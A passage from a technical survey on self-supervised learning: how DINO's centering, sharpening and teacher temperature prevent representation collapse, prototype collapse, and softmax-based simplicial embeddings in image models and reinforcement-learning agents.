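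$$P_s^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau_s)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau_s)},\qquad P_t^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big((t_k-c_k)/\tau_t\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((t_j-c_j)/\tau_t\big)}.$$

The student's temperature $\tau_s$ is 0.1, and the teacher's temperature $\tau_t$ is lower. Dividing by this lower number is called sharpening. Subtracting $c$ is called centering, and $c$ is a moving average of the teacher's scores over batches of $B$ views:

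$$c \leftarrow m\,c + (1-m)\,\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} t(x_i).$$

The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k P_t^{(k)}\ln P_s^{(k)}$ between the teacher's and student's output distributions, averaged over pairs of different views. Gradients do not pass through the teacher, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the student's, as in BYOL.

To see what each operation does, suppose the teacher's scores on three prototypes are (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) for the dog and (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) for the bus. The center is then (0.5, 0.15, 0.15).

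| Teacher's operations | Output for the dog | Output for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening only, $\tau_t = 0.04$ | (0.999, 0.001, 0.000) | (0.999, 0.000, 0.001) |
| Centering only, $\tau_t = 1$ | (0.33, 0.35, 0.32) | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) |
| Both, $\tau_t = 0.04$ | (0.21, 0.73, 0.06) | (0.21, 0.06, 0.73) |

Sharpening alone widens the gap between the prototype that scores highest for both photographs and the other prototypes. Centering alone removes this shared gap but leaves both outputs nearly uniform. Using both magnifies the differences between the photographs.

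Sharpening cannot reverse a collapse that is already complete. If the teacher gives every image the same scores, the center soon equals those scores. Subtracting it then leaves zeros, and the softmax of zeros is uniform at any temperature.

### The entropy and KL test

Caron and colleagues used the two parts of the loss, the teacher's entropy and the KL divergence, to detect collapse. Because of the stop-gradient, the student can reduce only the KL divergence, not the entropy $h(P_t)$, which depends on the teacher's scores, center and temperature. Training can therefore settle at a uniform output even though the loss there is $\ln 65{,}536 \approx 11.1$, far above the minimum of 0.

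*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* tracked the teacher's entropy and the KL divergence between teacher and student during training, with and without each of centering and sharpening. When either operation was missing, the KL divergence fell to 0. The entropy fell to 0 without centering (one-hot collapse) and rose to $\ln K$ without sharpening (uniform collapse). With both operations, neither collapse occurred.

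A KL divergence of 0 means only that the student's and teacher's outputs match. Once their weights have converged, the two networks compute nearly the same scores but divide them by different temperatures, so their outputs can match exactly only if the scores follow the same pattern for every input. Nearly one-hot outputs can still match closely, however, so a KL divergence and an entropy that are both near 0 could indicate either one-hot collapse or a model that sorts its inputs cleanly into different categories.

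*Asymmetric Dual Self-Distillation for 3D Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by measuring both the entropy of each individual output and the entropy of the average output over a batch. With both operations, the entropy of the average output stayed high while the individual outputs became sharper, which is the healthy pattern. With neither, the individual outputs became uniform over the 4,096 coordinates even though the KL divergence was not zero, so a nonzero KL divergence does not rule out collapse either.

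Checking only the entropy of individual outputs can also miss a collapse. Nilsson, Lapin and colleagues (2026) adapted DINO to mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments, in *dIon*. They logged the teacher's entropy, the KL divergence and the largest variance of any student output coordinate across a batch. In one early run, student and teacher converged to a single output distribution for all inputs. The KL divergence and the variance fell to nearly zero, but the entropy stayed moderate because the shared distribution was neither flat nor one-hot.

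### How low the teacher temperature must be

Caron and colleagues found that with a fixed teacher temperature $\tau_t$ above 0.06, the loss always converged to $\ln K$, the value for uniform collapse. Higher temperatures did not cause collapse if training started at a lower one. Their standard recipe raises $\tau_t$ from 0.04 to 0.07 over the first 30 epochs.

A rough calculation suggests why the teacher has to be sharper than the student. Near a uniform output, the softmax is almost linear, and a centred teacher score $t_k$ changes the probability of coordinate $k$ from $1/K$ to about $(1+t_k/\tau_t)/K$. The student sees a different view, from which it can predict only a fraction $\rho$ of this score. To match the teacher as well as possible, its own score has to be

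$$s_k \approx \rho\,\frac{\tau_s}{\tau_t}\,t_k.$$

Differences between images grow if $\tau_t$ is below $\rho\,\tau_s$ and fade if it is above. With $\tau_s = 0.1$, a threshold of 0.06 would correspond to $\rho = 0.6$. An untrained network scores two views of one image less consistently, so $\rho$ is probably low at first and rises with training. This would explain why a temperature of 0.07 is safe only later. The outputs may also be too far from uniform by then to return to it. The calculation assumes that the student learns its best response at every step, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than the exact threshold.

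Too low a temperature is also harmful. The review *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* compares teacher temperatures for DINO trained on voices, using the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. It was 23.18% at a temperature of 0.01 and 6.04% at a fixed 0.04. The review describes the 0.01 run as collapsing, but guessing would give 50%, so the encoder had still learned something. The fixed 0.04 also gave the best score on the review's other error measure, ahead of the runs with a warm-up. A warm-up therefore doesn't always help when the final temperature is low enough to be safe from the start.

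The runs by Nilsson and colleagues produced failures in both directions. All started from a teacher temperature of 0.03.

| Final $\tau_t$ | Warm-up | Teacher's averaging rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 30 epochs | 0.996 to 0.9995 | all inputs get one output distribution |
| 0.07 | 30 epochs | from 0.997 | entropy falls towards 0 for several epochs, then partly recovers |
| 0.07 | 10 epochs | 0.998 to 1 | stable |

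A slow warm-up keeps the temperature low for longer, which is consistent with the excessive sharpening in the second row. But the teacher's averaging rate changed along with the temperature schedule, so these runs can't separate their effects. Nilsson and colleagues used the stable schedule for their final model without further tuning. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes DINO's defence against collapse as an empirical design that depends on careful tuning of the center and the temperature, and these experiments support that description.

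### The speed of the center and of the teacher

The center has to update quickly enough to follow changes in the scores. An average with rate $m$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-m)$ batches. Caron and colleagues obtained a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 69.7% with $m = 0.9$ and 69.4% with $m = 0.99$, but only 0.1% with $m = 0.999$. At $m = 0.999$ the center covers about 1,000 batches, so a prototype that starts to dominate probably keeps its advantage for too long.

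DINO also needs a teacher that lags behind the student by more than one step. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 72.8% with a moving-average teacher, but 0.1% when the teacher was a copy of the current student or of the student one step earlier. A copy from the previous epoch reached 66.6%, so the teacher does not have to be an average. The moving-average teacher was also more accurate than the student throughout training, which gave the student a better target to learn from.

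Adding a predictor to DINO changed linear-probe accuracy little, from 76.1% to 75.6%. Removing BYOL's predictor reduced its accuracy on ViT-S from 71.4% to 0.1%. With the teacher's output centered, BYOL reached 52.6% without a predictor or batch normalization in the projector. Caron and colleagues think accuracy remained so far below 71.4% because BYOL has no softmax to sharpen.

Centering can prevent complete collapse in BYOL because BYOL compares only the directions of its outputs. If every image had the same projection, subtracting the average would leave a zero vector, which has no direction to match. Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Common Stability Mechanism behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* that contrastive methods, BYOL, SimSiam and DINO all avoid collapse by keeping the average output close to zero. For outputs of length 1, the total variance is 1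 minus the squared length of their average, so variance is highest when the average is zero. A zero average does not rule out dimensional collapse, since outputs split evenly between two opposite points average to zero but have rank 1.

### Balanced assignment and mean-entropy terms

Balanced assignment is a stricter alternative to centering. It adjusts a whole batch of teacher outputs so that every prototype receives the same total probability. The usual method is the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which DINO's predecessor SwAV used. It starts from a table of $\exp(t_k/\tau)$ values, with one row per image and one column per prototype, and repeatedly divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum.

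Suppose a batch has an image of a dog and an image of a bus, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) over two prototypes. Balanced assignment first divides each column by its sum, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8). It then rescales each row to sum to 1, which gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.67). Both images favoured the first prototype at the start, but the bus now favours the second. If the two rows had been identical, both would have become (0.5, 0.5). Balanced assignment therefore prevents one-hot collapse but, like centering, still needs a low temperature to prevent uniform collapse.

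Caron and colleagues compared these operations on the teacher's scores, with and without a moving-average teacher. They also tested a simplified version, equivalent to a single round of Sinkhorn-Knopp, which applies a softmax across the images in the batch for each prototype and then rescales each image's row. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

| Operation on the teacher's scores | Moving-average teacher | Copy of the student |
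|---|---|---|
| Centering | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Softmax across the batch | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| Sinkhorn-Knopp | 76.0% | 71.8% |

With a slowly updated teacher, the choice between centering and balancing the batch hardly matters. Without one, only balancing prevents collapse. Centering subtracts one average from the scores of all images, whereas balancing forces the images in each batch to spread across the prototypes, even if the scores shift quickly. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) notes that Sinkhorn-Knopp, a balancing method, has no parameters to tune but takes more computation than a subtraction. Its output for each image also depends on all the images in the batch.

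A mean-entropy term puts the same pressure on the student. It adds to the loss the KL divergence between the student's average output $\bar p$ over a batch and the uniform distribution, which is

$$\ln K - h(\bar p).$$

This is 0 when the batch uses all prototypes equally and $\ln K$ when every output is the same one-hot vector. It is also 0 when each output is uniform, so a mean-entropy term must be combined with sharp teacher targets.

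Govindarajan and colleagues compared the three approaches in iBOT, which extends DINO by also predicting the outputs for hidden patches. The version of centering they tested averages the teacher's probabilities and subtracts the logarithm of the average. They showed that this equals one round of Sinkhorn-Knopp, except that the average runs over many batches instead of one. This centering gave the highest nearest-neighbour accuracy at three computing budgets, with the largest lead at the smallest budget, where batches were small. They suspect that a single small batch gives too noisy an estimate of how often the model uses each of its thousands of prototypes.

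The same group had introduced this form of centering in *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2024), which studies DINO as a clustering model. The centering raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 70.18% to 70.49% in standard DINO, and by 0.35 and 0.66 points in two variants that scale the prototypes differently. These gains are small, and each figure is an average of only two runs.

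### Why subtracting an average balances the prototypes

Caron and colleagues justified centering by experiment. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, derived it from an objective. They treat the prototypes as cluster centres and minimise the KL divergence of the teacher's output from the student's, plus a term that rewards equal use of all clusters. For a fixed student, setting the derivative to zero gives the teacher

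$$Q(k\mid x) \propto \frac{P(k\mid x)}{Q(k)},$$

where $Q(k)$ is the average probability of cluster $k$ over the data. Crowded clusters lose weight and empty ones gain it.

To get from this division to centering, they replace an average of exponentials by the exponential of an average:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(\frac{t_k(x_i)}{\tau_t}\right) \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{t_k(x_i)}{\tau_t}\right).$$

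This is Jensen's inequality. Dividing by the right-hand side is the same as subtracting the average score before the softmax, as DINO does.

The two sides can differ a lot at DINO's temperatures. If a prototype scores 0.3 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, then at $\tau_t = 0.07$ the left-hand side is about 8.2 and the right-hand side about 1.5, so centering corrects much less than the exact division would. The gap grows as the temperature falls. This agrees with the small advantage of averaging probabilities instead of scores.

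Kittler and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, but they attribute this to high temperatures and describe the teacher's temperature as higher than the student's. In their formula, however, low temperatures make the exponents larger, and DINO's teacher has a lower temperature than the student.

The derivation also explains why DINO uses centering but not why it uses sharpening. If the student and teacher both give uniform outputs, the KL divergence is 0 and all clusters are used equally, so uniform collapse minimises the derived objective.

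### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 use

Later versions of DINO replaced centering with balanced assignment. The recipe in *DINOv2* (2023) combines DINO's loss with iBOT's patch-level loss and applies three rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp to the teacher. It also adds a KoLeo term, which pushes each image's representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. For $n$ representations scaled to length 1, with $d_i$ the distance from representation $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the term is

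$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln d_i.$$

The developers added the changes to iBOT one at a time and measured ImageNet accuracy after each. KoLeo raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9% and linear-probe accuracy from 81.9% to 82.5%. Later, replacing centering with Sinkhorn-Knopp left the two accuracies unchanged at 81.7% and 84.7%. The developers had already tuned the warm-up schedules and enlarged the batch by then, so the result shows only that centering was adequate in a stable recipe.

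*DINOv3* (2025) scaled this approach up to a network of 6.7 billion weights and about 256,000 prototypes for the image-level loss. It used Sinkhorn-Knopp for both losses and gave KoLeo a weight of 0.1. So that training could continue indefinitely, the developers kept the learning rate, the weight decay and the teacher's averaging rate constant. They warmed up only the learning rate and the teacher temperature, which they considered necessary for training to start properly.

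### Partial prototype collapse

Centering, balanced assignment and mean-entropy terms all control the average output. A model can also make this average uniform by duplicating prototypes. Suppose a model has ten prototypes and sorts its images into three groups with 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. If it gives the groups five, three and two identical prototypes respectively, each prototype receives an average probability of exactly 10%.

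Govindarajan and colleagues call this partial prototype collapse. They count two prototypes as duplicates if the cosine distance between them is below 0.025, an angle of about 13 degrees. The DINO-family model described earlier had 1,157 distinct prototypes, and they found that a larger model had only 939 out of 65,536. Prototypes with more copies also tended to receive more data, as the example predicts. Sharpening prevents all prototypes from merging into one but does not keep them all distinct. In their iBOT experiments, raising the initial number $K$ did not increase the number of distinct prototypes, so $K$ did not control how finely the model divided the data.

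Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, applied the same cut-off to published models.

| Model | Initial prototypes | Distinct prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 (1.5%) |
| DINOv2, image-level loss | 131,072 | 2,556 (2%) |
| DINOv2, patch-level loss | 131,072 | 110,201 (84%) |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 (11%) |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 (99.9%) |

DINOv2's image-level prototypes collapsed despite balanced assignment and the KoLeo loss, which spreads out the representations but not the prototypes. CARP, a related clustering method, compares each image with random subsets of the prototypes. CAPI predicts hidden patches and learns the teacher's prototypes in a separate clustering step.

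Arteaga and colleagues concluded from CAPI that the prototypes collapse because they learn from the same loss as the encoder, and merging prototypes can reduce that loss without improving the encoder. Two-thirds of the prototypes had already merged after ten epochs. To test the explanation, they fitted the prototypes separately, as the centres of a Gaussian mixture that follows the representations during training. All the prototypes then remained distinct, even when any two within 60 degrees of each other were counted as merged.

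Making prototypes distinct did not reliably improve representations. In CARP with a ResNet-50, separate fitting raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7% to 69.1%, but linear-probe accuracy stayed at 75.3%. Govindarajan and colleagues used a milder remedy, a KoLeo term on the prototypes themselves. In a small iBOT model trained on iNaturalist 2018, which covers 8,142 species, many with few photographs, this term raised the number of distinct prototypes from 1,804 to 7,895 and linear-probe accuracy from 50.1% to 51.1%.

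Arteaga and colleagues tried both remedies on the same dataset. For DINO, the KoLeo term raised accuracy from 45.3% to 49.0%, while separate fitting lowered it to 36.2%. For CARP, the KoLeo term lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.9% to 45.3%, and separate fitting raised it to 48.9%. They attribute DINO's drop in accuracy under separate fitting to its sensitivity to very diverse prototypes. On ImageNet, DINO with separate fitting trained stably only after extensive tuning, and those settings did not carry over to iNaturalist.

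## Experiments with a softmax placed on the encoder output

DINO uses its softmax only to compute the loss and discards it after pre-training. SEM applies its softmax to the encoder's output, so the softmax remains part of the representation that later tasks use. SEM has improved results in image models and in agents that control simulated robots. It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on the temperature.

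### SEM inside BYOL

Lavoie and colleagues insert SEM between BYOL's encoder and projector, in both the student and the teacher. A ResNet-18 encoder outputs 512 numbers. The embedder, a linear layer followed by batch normalization, turns these into 65,000 scores in 5,000 groups of 13.

This design uses separate temperatures for pre-training and for the later classifier. The pre-training temperature shapes what the encoder learns, and the teacher can have its own temperature because no gradient passes through it. After pre-training, the encoder and embedder are frozen, and the classifier can use any temperature. A temperature of 0 turns every group into a one-hot vector.

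A softmax depends only on the ratio of the scores to the temperature, so a network could cancel a low temperature by shrinking its scores. The entropies Lavoie and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 show that the network did not do this. Most groups were close to one-hot at a temperature of 0.01 and close to uniform at high temperatures. As in DINO, low entropy in individual outputs does not rule out one-hot collapse.

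### Accuracy on CIFAR-100

Lavoie and colleagues added SEM to seven self-supervised methods and trained each for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive, SwAV and DINO match images to prototypes, and Barlow Twins and VICReg add loss terms that reward varied outputs. The table shows the student's pre-training temperature and the linear-probe accuracy averaged over five runs.

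| Method | Without SEM | With SEM | Gain | SEM temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 65.8% | 69.5% | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| MoCo | 69.3% | 71.0% | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| BYOL | 70.7% | 73.9% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 70.7% | 73.0% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| SwAV | 64.6% | 67.7% | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| DINO | 66.8% | 69.2% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| VICReg | 68.5% | 71.4% | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by far more than the variation between runs. The temperatures, chosen on held-out training images, differ by up to a factor of 25, even though all seven methods used the same number and size of groups. BYOL's gain came at a temperature of 1.0, which does not force the outputs to be sharp. If the 13 scores in a group were drawn from a standard normal distribution, the largest output would typically be about 0.3. The improvement therefore does not require nearly one-hot outputs during pre-training. The best classifier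 for this BYOL model used a temperature of 0.1, which produces much sharper outputs from the same scores.

SEM also makes the representation much larger, and a larger representation alone could help a linear classifier. To test this, Lavoie and colleagues trained BYOL with a ResNet-50 and the same embedder but no softmax.

| Softmax in pre-training | Classifier's input | Softmax for the classifier | Accuracy |
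|---|---|---|---|
| no | encoder output (2,048 numbers) | no | 74.2% |
| no | 65,000 scores | no | 69.8% |
| no | 65,000 scores | temperature 0.1 | 72.3% |
| yes | 65,000 scores | temperature 0.1 | 77.3% |

The larger representation on its own lowered accuracy. Adding a softmax after pre-training recovered 2.5 points, and using it during pre-training as well added another 5. Theorem 1 concerns only the classifier, so it cannot explain those 5 points. But most of the benefit disappeared when Lavoie and colleagues used the softmax only in pre-training, so it also has to stay in place for the classifier.

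The pre-training gain may come from the softmax reducing dimensional collapse. Lavoie and colleagues computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of the scores, before the softmax, on CIFAR-100 test images. With at least 500 groups, the singular values stayed high until the 2,048th and then dropped. The scores therefore varied in as many directions as possible, since a linear layer computes them from the ResNet-50 encoder's 2,048 outputs. These measurements were taken before the softmax, so they do not show how widely its outputs vary.

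SEM is sensitive to the layer that produces the scores. Removing batch normalization from the embedder lowered the accuracy of BYOL with SEM from 73.9% to 57.9%, and turning off weight decay as well raised it only to 67.2%. With batch normalization but no weight decay, accuracy was 68.3%. Replacing the linear layer with a one-hidden-layer network gave 65.0%, and applying the softmax directly to the encoder's 512 outputs gave 63.0%. All of these variants are less accurate than BYOL without SEM, so a softmax on the encoder output does not always help.

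SEM's overhead is mostly memory. With a ResNet-18, it raises the number of weights during pre-training from 16.5 million to 313.7 million, mainly because the projector's first layer takes 65,000 inputs. Splitting the embedder and that layer into eight separate blocks cuts the total to 51.9 million weights and still gives 73.3% accuracy.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and other datasets

On ImageNet, Lavoie and colleagues trained BYOL for 200 epochs with a softmax over each group of 21 numbers in the encoder output. The temperature was 0.16 for the student and 0.04 for the teacher, so the teacher was sharper, as in DINO. With a ResNet-50, the softmax raised accuracy from 71.9% to 74.1%. It also raised accuracy on altered test sets, for example from 39.5% to 43.4% on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. After fine-tuning the encoder on 1% of the ImageNet labels, accuracy rose from 51.6%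 to 56.7%.

Lavoie and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on six other datasets, using one-hot codes to save memory, which is equivalent to a classifier temperature of 0. SEM improved accuracy on five of the six, for example from 74.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On DTD, a dataset of textures, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.9%. They suspect that one-hot codes discard detail that textures require. They note in support that SEM did better than BYOL on DTD (71.3% against 69.2%) when they fine-tuned the whole network with a temperature of 1. But fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature.

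### Temperature, group size and number of groups

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose steeply with the group size $V$ up to 13 and then levelled off. It kept rising with the number of groups $L$ up to 10,000, the largest value tested. Many small groups gave higher accuracy for the size of the representation than a few large ones. With a ResNet-50, 64 groups of 1,024 numbers were only about as accurate as 50 groups of 13, although the representation was a hundred times larger.

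The best pre-training temperature was higher for larger groups. Lavoie and colleagues compare this with attention, the mechanism in transformers that weights inputs by a softmax, where vectors with more dimensions also call for a higher temperature. The comparison is loose because attention scores are dot products, which vary more when the vectors have more dimensions, however many scores enter the softmax. SEM's scores come from a linear layer and do not grow with the group size $V$ in this way. Group size is also not the only influence, since the temperature used for BYOL was much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although the ImageNet groups were larger.

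Models with more groups tolerated lower classifier temperatures. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that having many groups spreads out the information about an image, so each group can lose detail without much harm. This is consistent with the $L \log V$ upper limit on the information in one-hot codes, which rises much faster with $L$ than with $V$.

### One-hot codes during and after pre-training

If the only purpose of a low temperature is to produce one-hot codes, the encoder could produce them directly. Lavoie and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing so in BYOL and compared them with an SEM model whose outputs were converted to one-hot codes after pre-training. All results are for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18.

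| Representation | Codes during pre-training | Codes for the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | continuous | continuous | 70.7% |
| BYOL with Gumbel straight-through | one-hot | one-hot | 48.6% |
| BYOL with vector quantization | discrete | discrete | 65.6% |
| BYOL with SEM | softmax | one-hot | 73.2% |
| BYOL with SEM | softmax | softmax, temperature 0.1 | 73.9% |

Picking the largest score gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores almost never changes which one is largest. Two methods avoid this problem by using the gradient of a different function from the one the network computes. The Gumbel straight-through method adds random noise to the scores and outputs a one-hot vector for the largest, but computes gradients as if the output were an ordinary softmax. Vector quantization replaces each group's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list and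 copies the gradient past this step.

Converting SEM's codes to one-hot, which keeps only the position of the largest score in each group, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points but still left it above plain BYOL. The Gumbel version had the same 5,000 groups of 13, so its codes could hold just as much information, yet its accuracy was 24.6 points lower than with SEM's one-hot codes. Its low accuracy must therefore come from what the encoder learned during pre-training, not from the format of the codes.

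Lavoie and colleagues attribute SEM's advantage partly to its exact gradients. This is plausible, but their experiment changes several things at once. Gumbel noise makes the codes random, so identical inputs can get different codes. If a group's two largest scores are tied and the others are far behind, two noisy draws disagree half the time. The encoder then has to match codes that differ by chance, which would make learning harder even with exact gradients.

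Vector quantization also has a lower capacity than SEM. The best version had 512 groups, each choosing from 128 learned vectors of 32 numbers, so its codes can hold at most $512 \times 7 = 3{,}584$ bits, compared with about 18,500 for SEM. Both are far more than a 100-class classifier needs, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Another difference is that the learned vectors have to be trained along with the encoder, which can fail in additional ways.

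The remaining settings could also matter. Lavoie and colleagues tuned the Gumbel temperature and the size for vector quantization, but SEM itself can lose 16 points when its embedder changes, and the hard codes may need different settings too. The representation may also have partially collapsed. An accuracy of 48.6% rules out complete collapse, since chance is 1%, but many groups could still have used only a few of their 13 codes. Counting the codes in use would test this. Rounding SEM's softmax to one-hot codes without adding noise would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of randomness.

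### TD-MPC2 and SimNorm

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, introduced an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. An encoder $h$ turns the current state $s_t$ into a representation $z_t$, and a second network $d$ predicts the next representation from $z_t$ and the chosen action $a_t$. Part of the loss is

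$$\|\, d(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(h(s_{t+1}))\,\|^2.$$

This resembles BYOL, with the next state in place of a second view and $d$ in place of the predictor. It is closest to SimSiam, because the target comes from the current encoder with a stop-gradient but no moving average. TD-MPC2 also trains the encoder to predict rewards and future returns. A constant representation cannot predict rewards that depend on the state, so these losses help prevent collapse.

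TD-MPC2 applies SEM's softmax to the outputs of both $h$ and $d$. Hansen and colleagues call this SimNorm. The standard model's representation has 512 numbers in 64 groups of 8, and the temperature is 1 in every experiment. As with SEM in general, the representation cannot shrink to zero, but it can still become constant.

Hansen and colleagues introduced SimNorm in TD-MPC2 because gradients sometimes exploded in the earlier version, TD-MPC. They found SimNorm essential for stable training on three difficult control tasks and on a set of 80 tasks. On some tasks, gradients exploded in TD-MPC but stayed stable in TD-MPC2, though the two methods also differ in other ways, such as layer normalization and the loss for rewards. Hansen and colleagues did not measure the rank or variance of the representations, so their results support SimNorm as a way to stabilize training but provide little evidence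 about collapse.

Their appendix also reverses the effect of temperature. It describes high values as giving one-hot codes and 0 as giving uniform ones, but their formula divides the scores by the temperature, which does the opposite.

*Escaping the One-Step Trap* (2026) describes SimNorm as a standard recipe against collapse in such models, but reports a weakness in models that generate a future state in a few steps. Their predicted representations stayed within SimNorm's bounds while the entropy rose from 0.398 to 0.700. This can happen when codes are mixed. The average of the one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which is a valid softmax output even if the encoder never produces it. The networks that take the representation as input had not been trained on such values, so bounded outputs can be unusable without having collapsed.

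### Hard codes in agents that predict their own representations

Two later agents trained successfully with hard codes, which is evidence that straight-through gradients can work. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024) trained an encoder to predict its own future representations, without a reward loss. The target came from a moving-average teacher, and the loss was based on cosine similarity, as in BYOL. Both branches passed each output through a tanh function, which limits its size, and then rounded it to one of a few levels. A typical model had 512 groups with 64 possible codes each.

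The rounding needs a straight-through gradient, as the Gumbel method does, but it adds no noise and has no learned list of vectors. Scannell and colleagues report that it preserved the rank of the representations and prevented collapse, and that their agent learned faster than four others on 20 simulated control tasks. This suggests that noise or the learned list may have contributed to the failures in BYOL. The evidence is indirect, because their inputs were measurements of a robot's state instead of images, and they measured success by reward instead of classification accuracy.

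*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei et al., 2025) used rounded codes in a model that also predicts rewards. The model predicts the next code by classification, trained with cross-entropy, and samples from this prediction with the Gumbel straight-through method. It performed competitively with TD-MPC2, so the Gumbel straight-through method can also work in a suitable setting. In the paper's experiments, learning discrete representations by classification had benefits over learning continuous ones by regression, as TD-MPC2 does.

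They also found rounded codes more effective than one-hot codes. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt2$ apart, the maximum distance between softmax outputs, so the distances don't reflect how similar the inputs are. For example, the one-hot code for a joint angle of 10 degrees is as far from the code for 11 degrees as from the code for 90. Rounded numbers keep close values close together.

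### SEM in actor-critic agents

In an actor-critic agent, one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts future reward. The critic's training targets depend on its own predictions and on the actor's behaviour, so they keep changing. Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that these changing targets make representations collapse, even though the agents have no loss that matches two views of the same input.

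In ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, shuffling the labels every 20 epochs lowered the effective rank of the representations and made more neurons inactive. Adding simplicial embeddings (SEM) reduced both effects. Effective rank here is the smallest number of directions that contain 99% of the variance.

Their main experiments added SEM just before the output layer of FastTD3, an agent designed for fast training on simulated humanoid robots. SEM sped up learning and raised final returns on five tasks, with six runs each. The gains were clear when SEM was in the actor and more moderate when it was only in the critic. On two of the tasks they also tracked the representations. SEM raised the effective rank of the actor's features and, later in training, of the critic's features. The entropy of the softmax groups fell during training. The higher rank of the actor's features suggests that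 this fall was not one-hot collapse and that different states kept different codes.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues also compared SEM with other ways of shaping the actor's output. Gumbel straight-through and vector quantization both gave lower returns than SEM, which they attribute to the straight-through gradient. iQRL's rounded codes make this explanation less certain. Scaling the features to length 1 also gave lower returns, so SEM's benefit probably does not come only from limiting the size of the representation.

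These experiments varied the number and size of the groups but not the temperature, so they give no evidence about how temperature affects collapse. With a single group, returns improved as the group grew. With 64 groups, group size made almost no difference, and groups of 4 sometimes did slightly better than larger ones.

SEM also helped two other agents for humanoid control, and it helped PPO, an agent that learns only from its most recent experience, on Atari games and robot simulations. In PQN, which has no separate actor and picks actions from its predicted rewards, SEM improved returns in a few Atari games, such as Asterix and BeamRider, but not on average.

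## Experiments on temperature in contrastive losses and supervised classifiers

Contrastive losses apply softmax over samples, while supervised classifiers apply it over classes. A low temperature pushes similar images apart in contrastive training, and a very high temperature confines the class scores to fewer directions in supervised training.

### Which negatives a contrastive loss pushes away

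Let $s_{ii}$ be the cosine similarity between view $i$ and its partner from the same photograph, and $s_{ij}$ its similarity to negative $j$. The softmax gives each candidate the probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where the sum includes the partner. The loss is $-\ln P_{ii}$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac1\tau\sum_{k\neq i}P_{ik},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac1\tau P_{ij}.$$

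The pull towards the partner is therefore as strong as the push away from all the negatives combined. Negative $j$ receives the share

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

of that push. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, used these shares to explain what the temperature does. Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarity 0.6 to a photograph of another dog, 0.3 to one of a cat and 0 to one of a bus.

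| Temperature τ | Share on the other dog | Share on the cat | Share on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.07 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |

At τ = 0.07, nearly all of the push falls on the most similar negative, which in this example shows the same kind of animal. Wang and Liu proved that the entropy of the negatives' shares of this push falls whenever the temperature falls, unless all the similarities are equal. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $1/\tau$ is $-1/\tau$ times the variance of the similarities, weighted by the shares, so it is never positive.

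As τ approaches 0, the loss approaches

$$\frac1\tau\max(s_{\max}-s_{ii},\,0),$$

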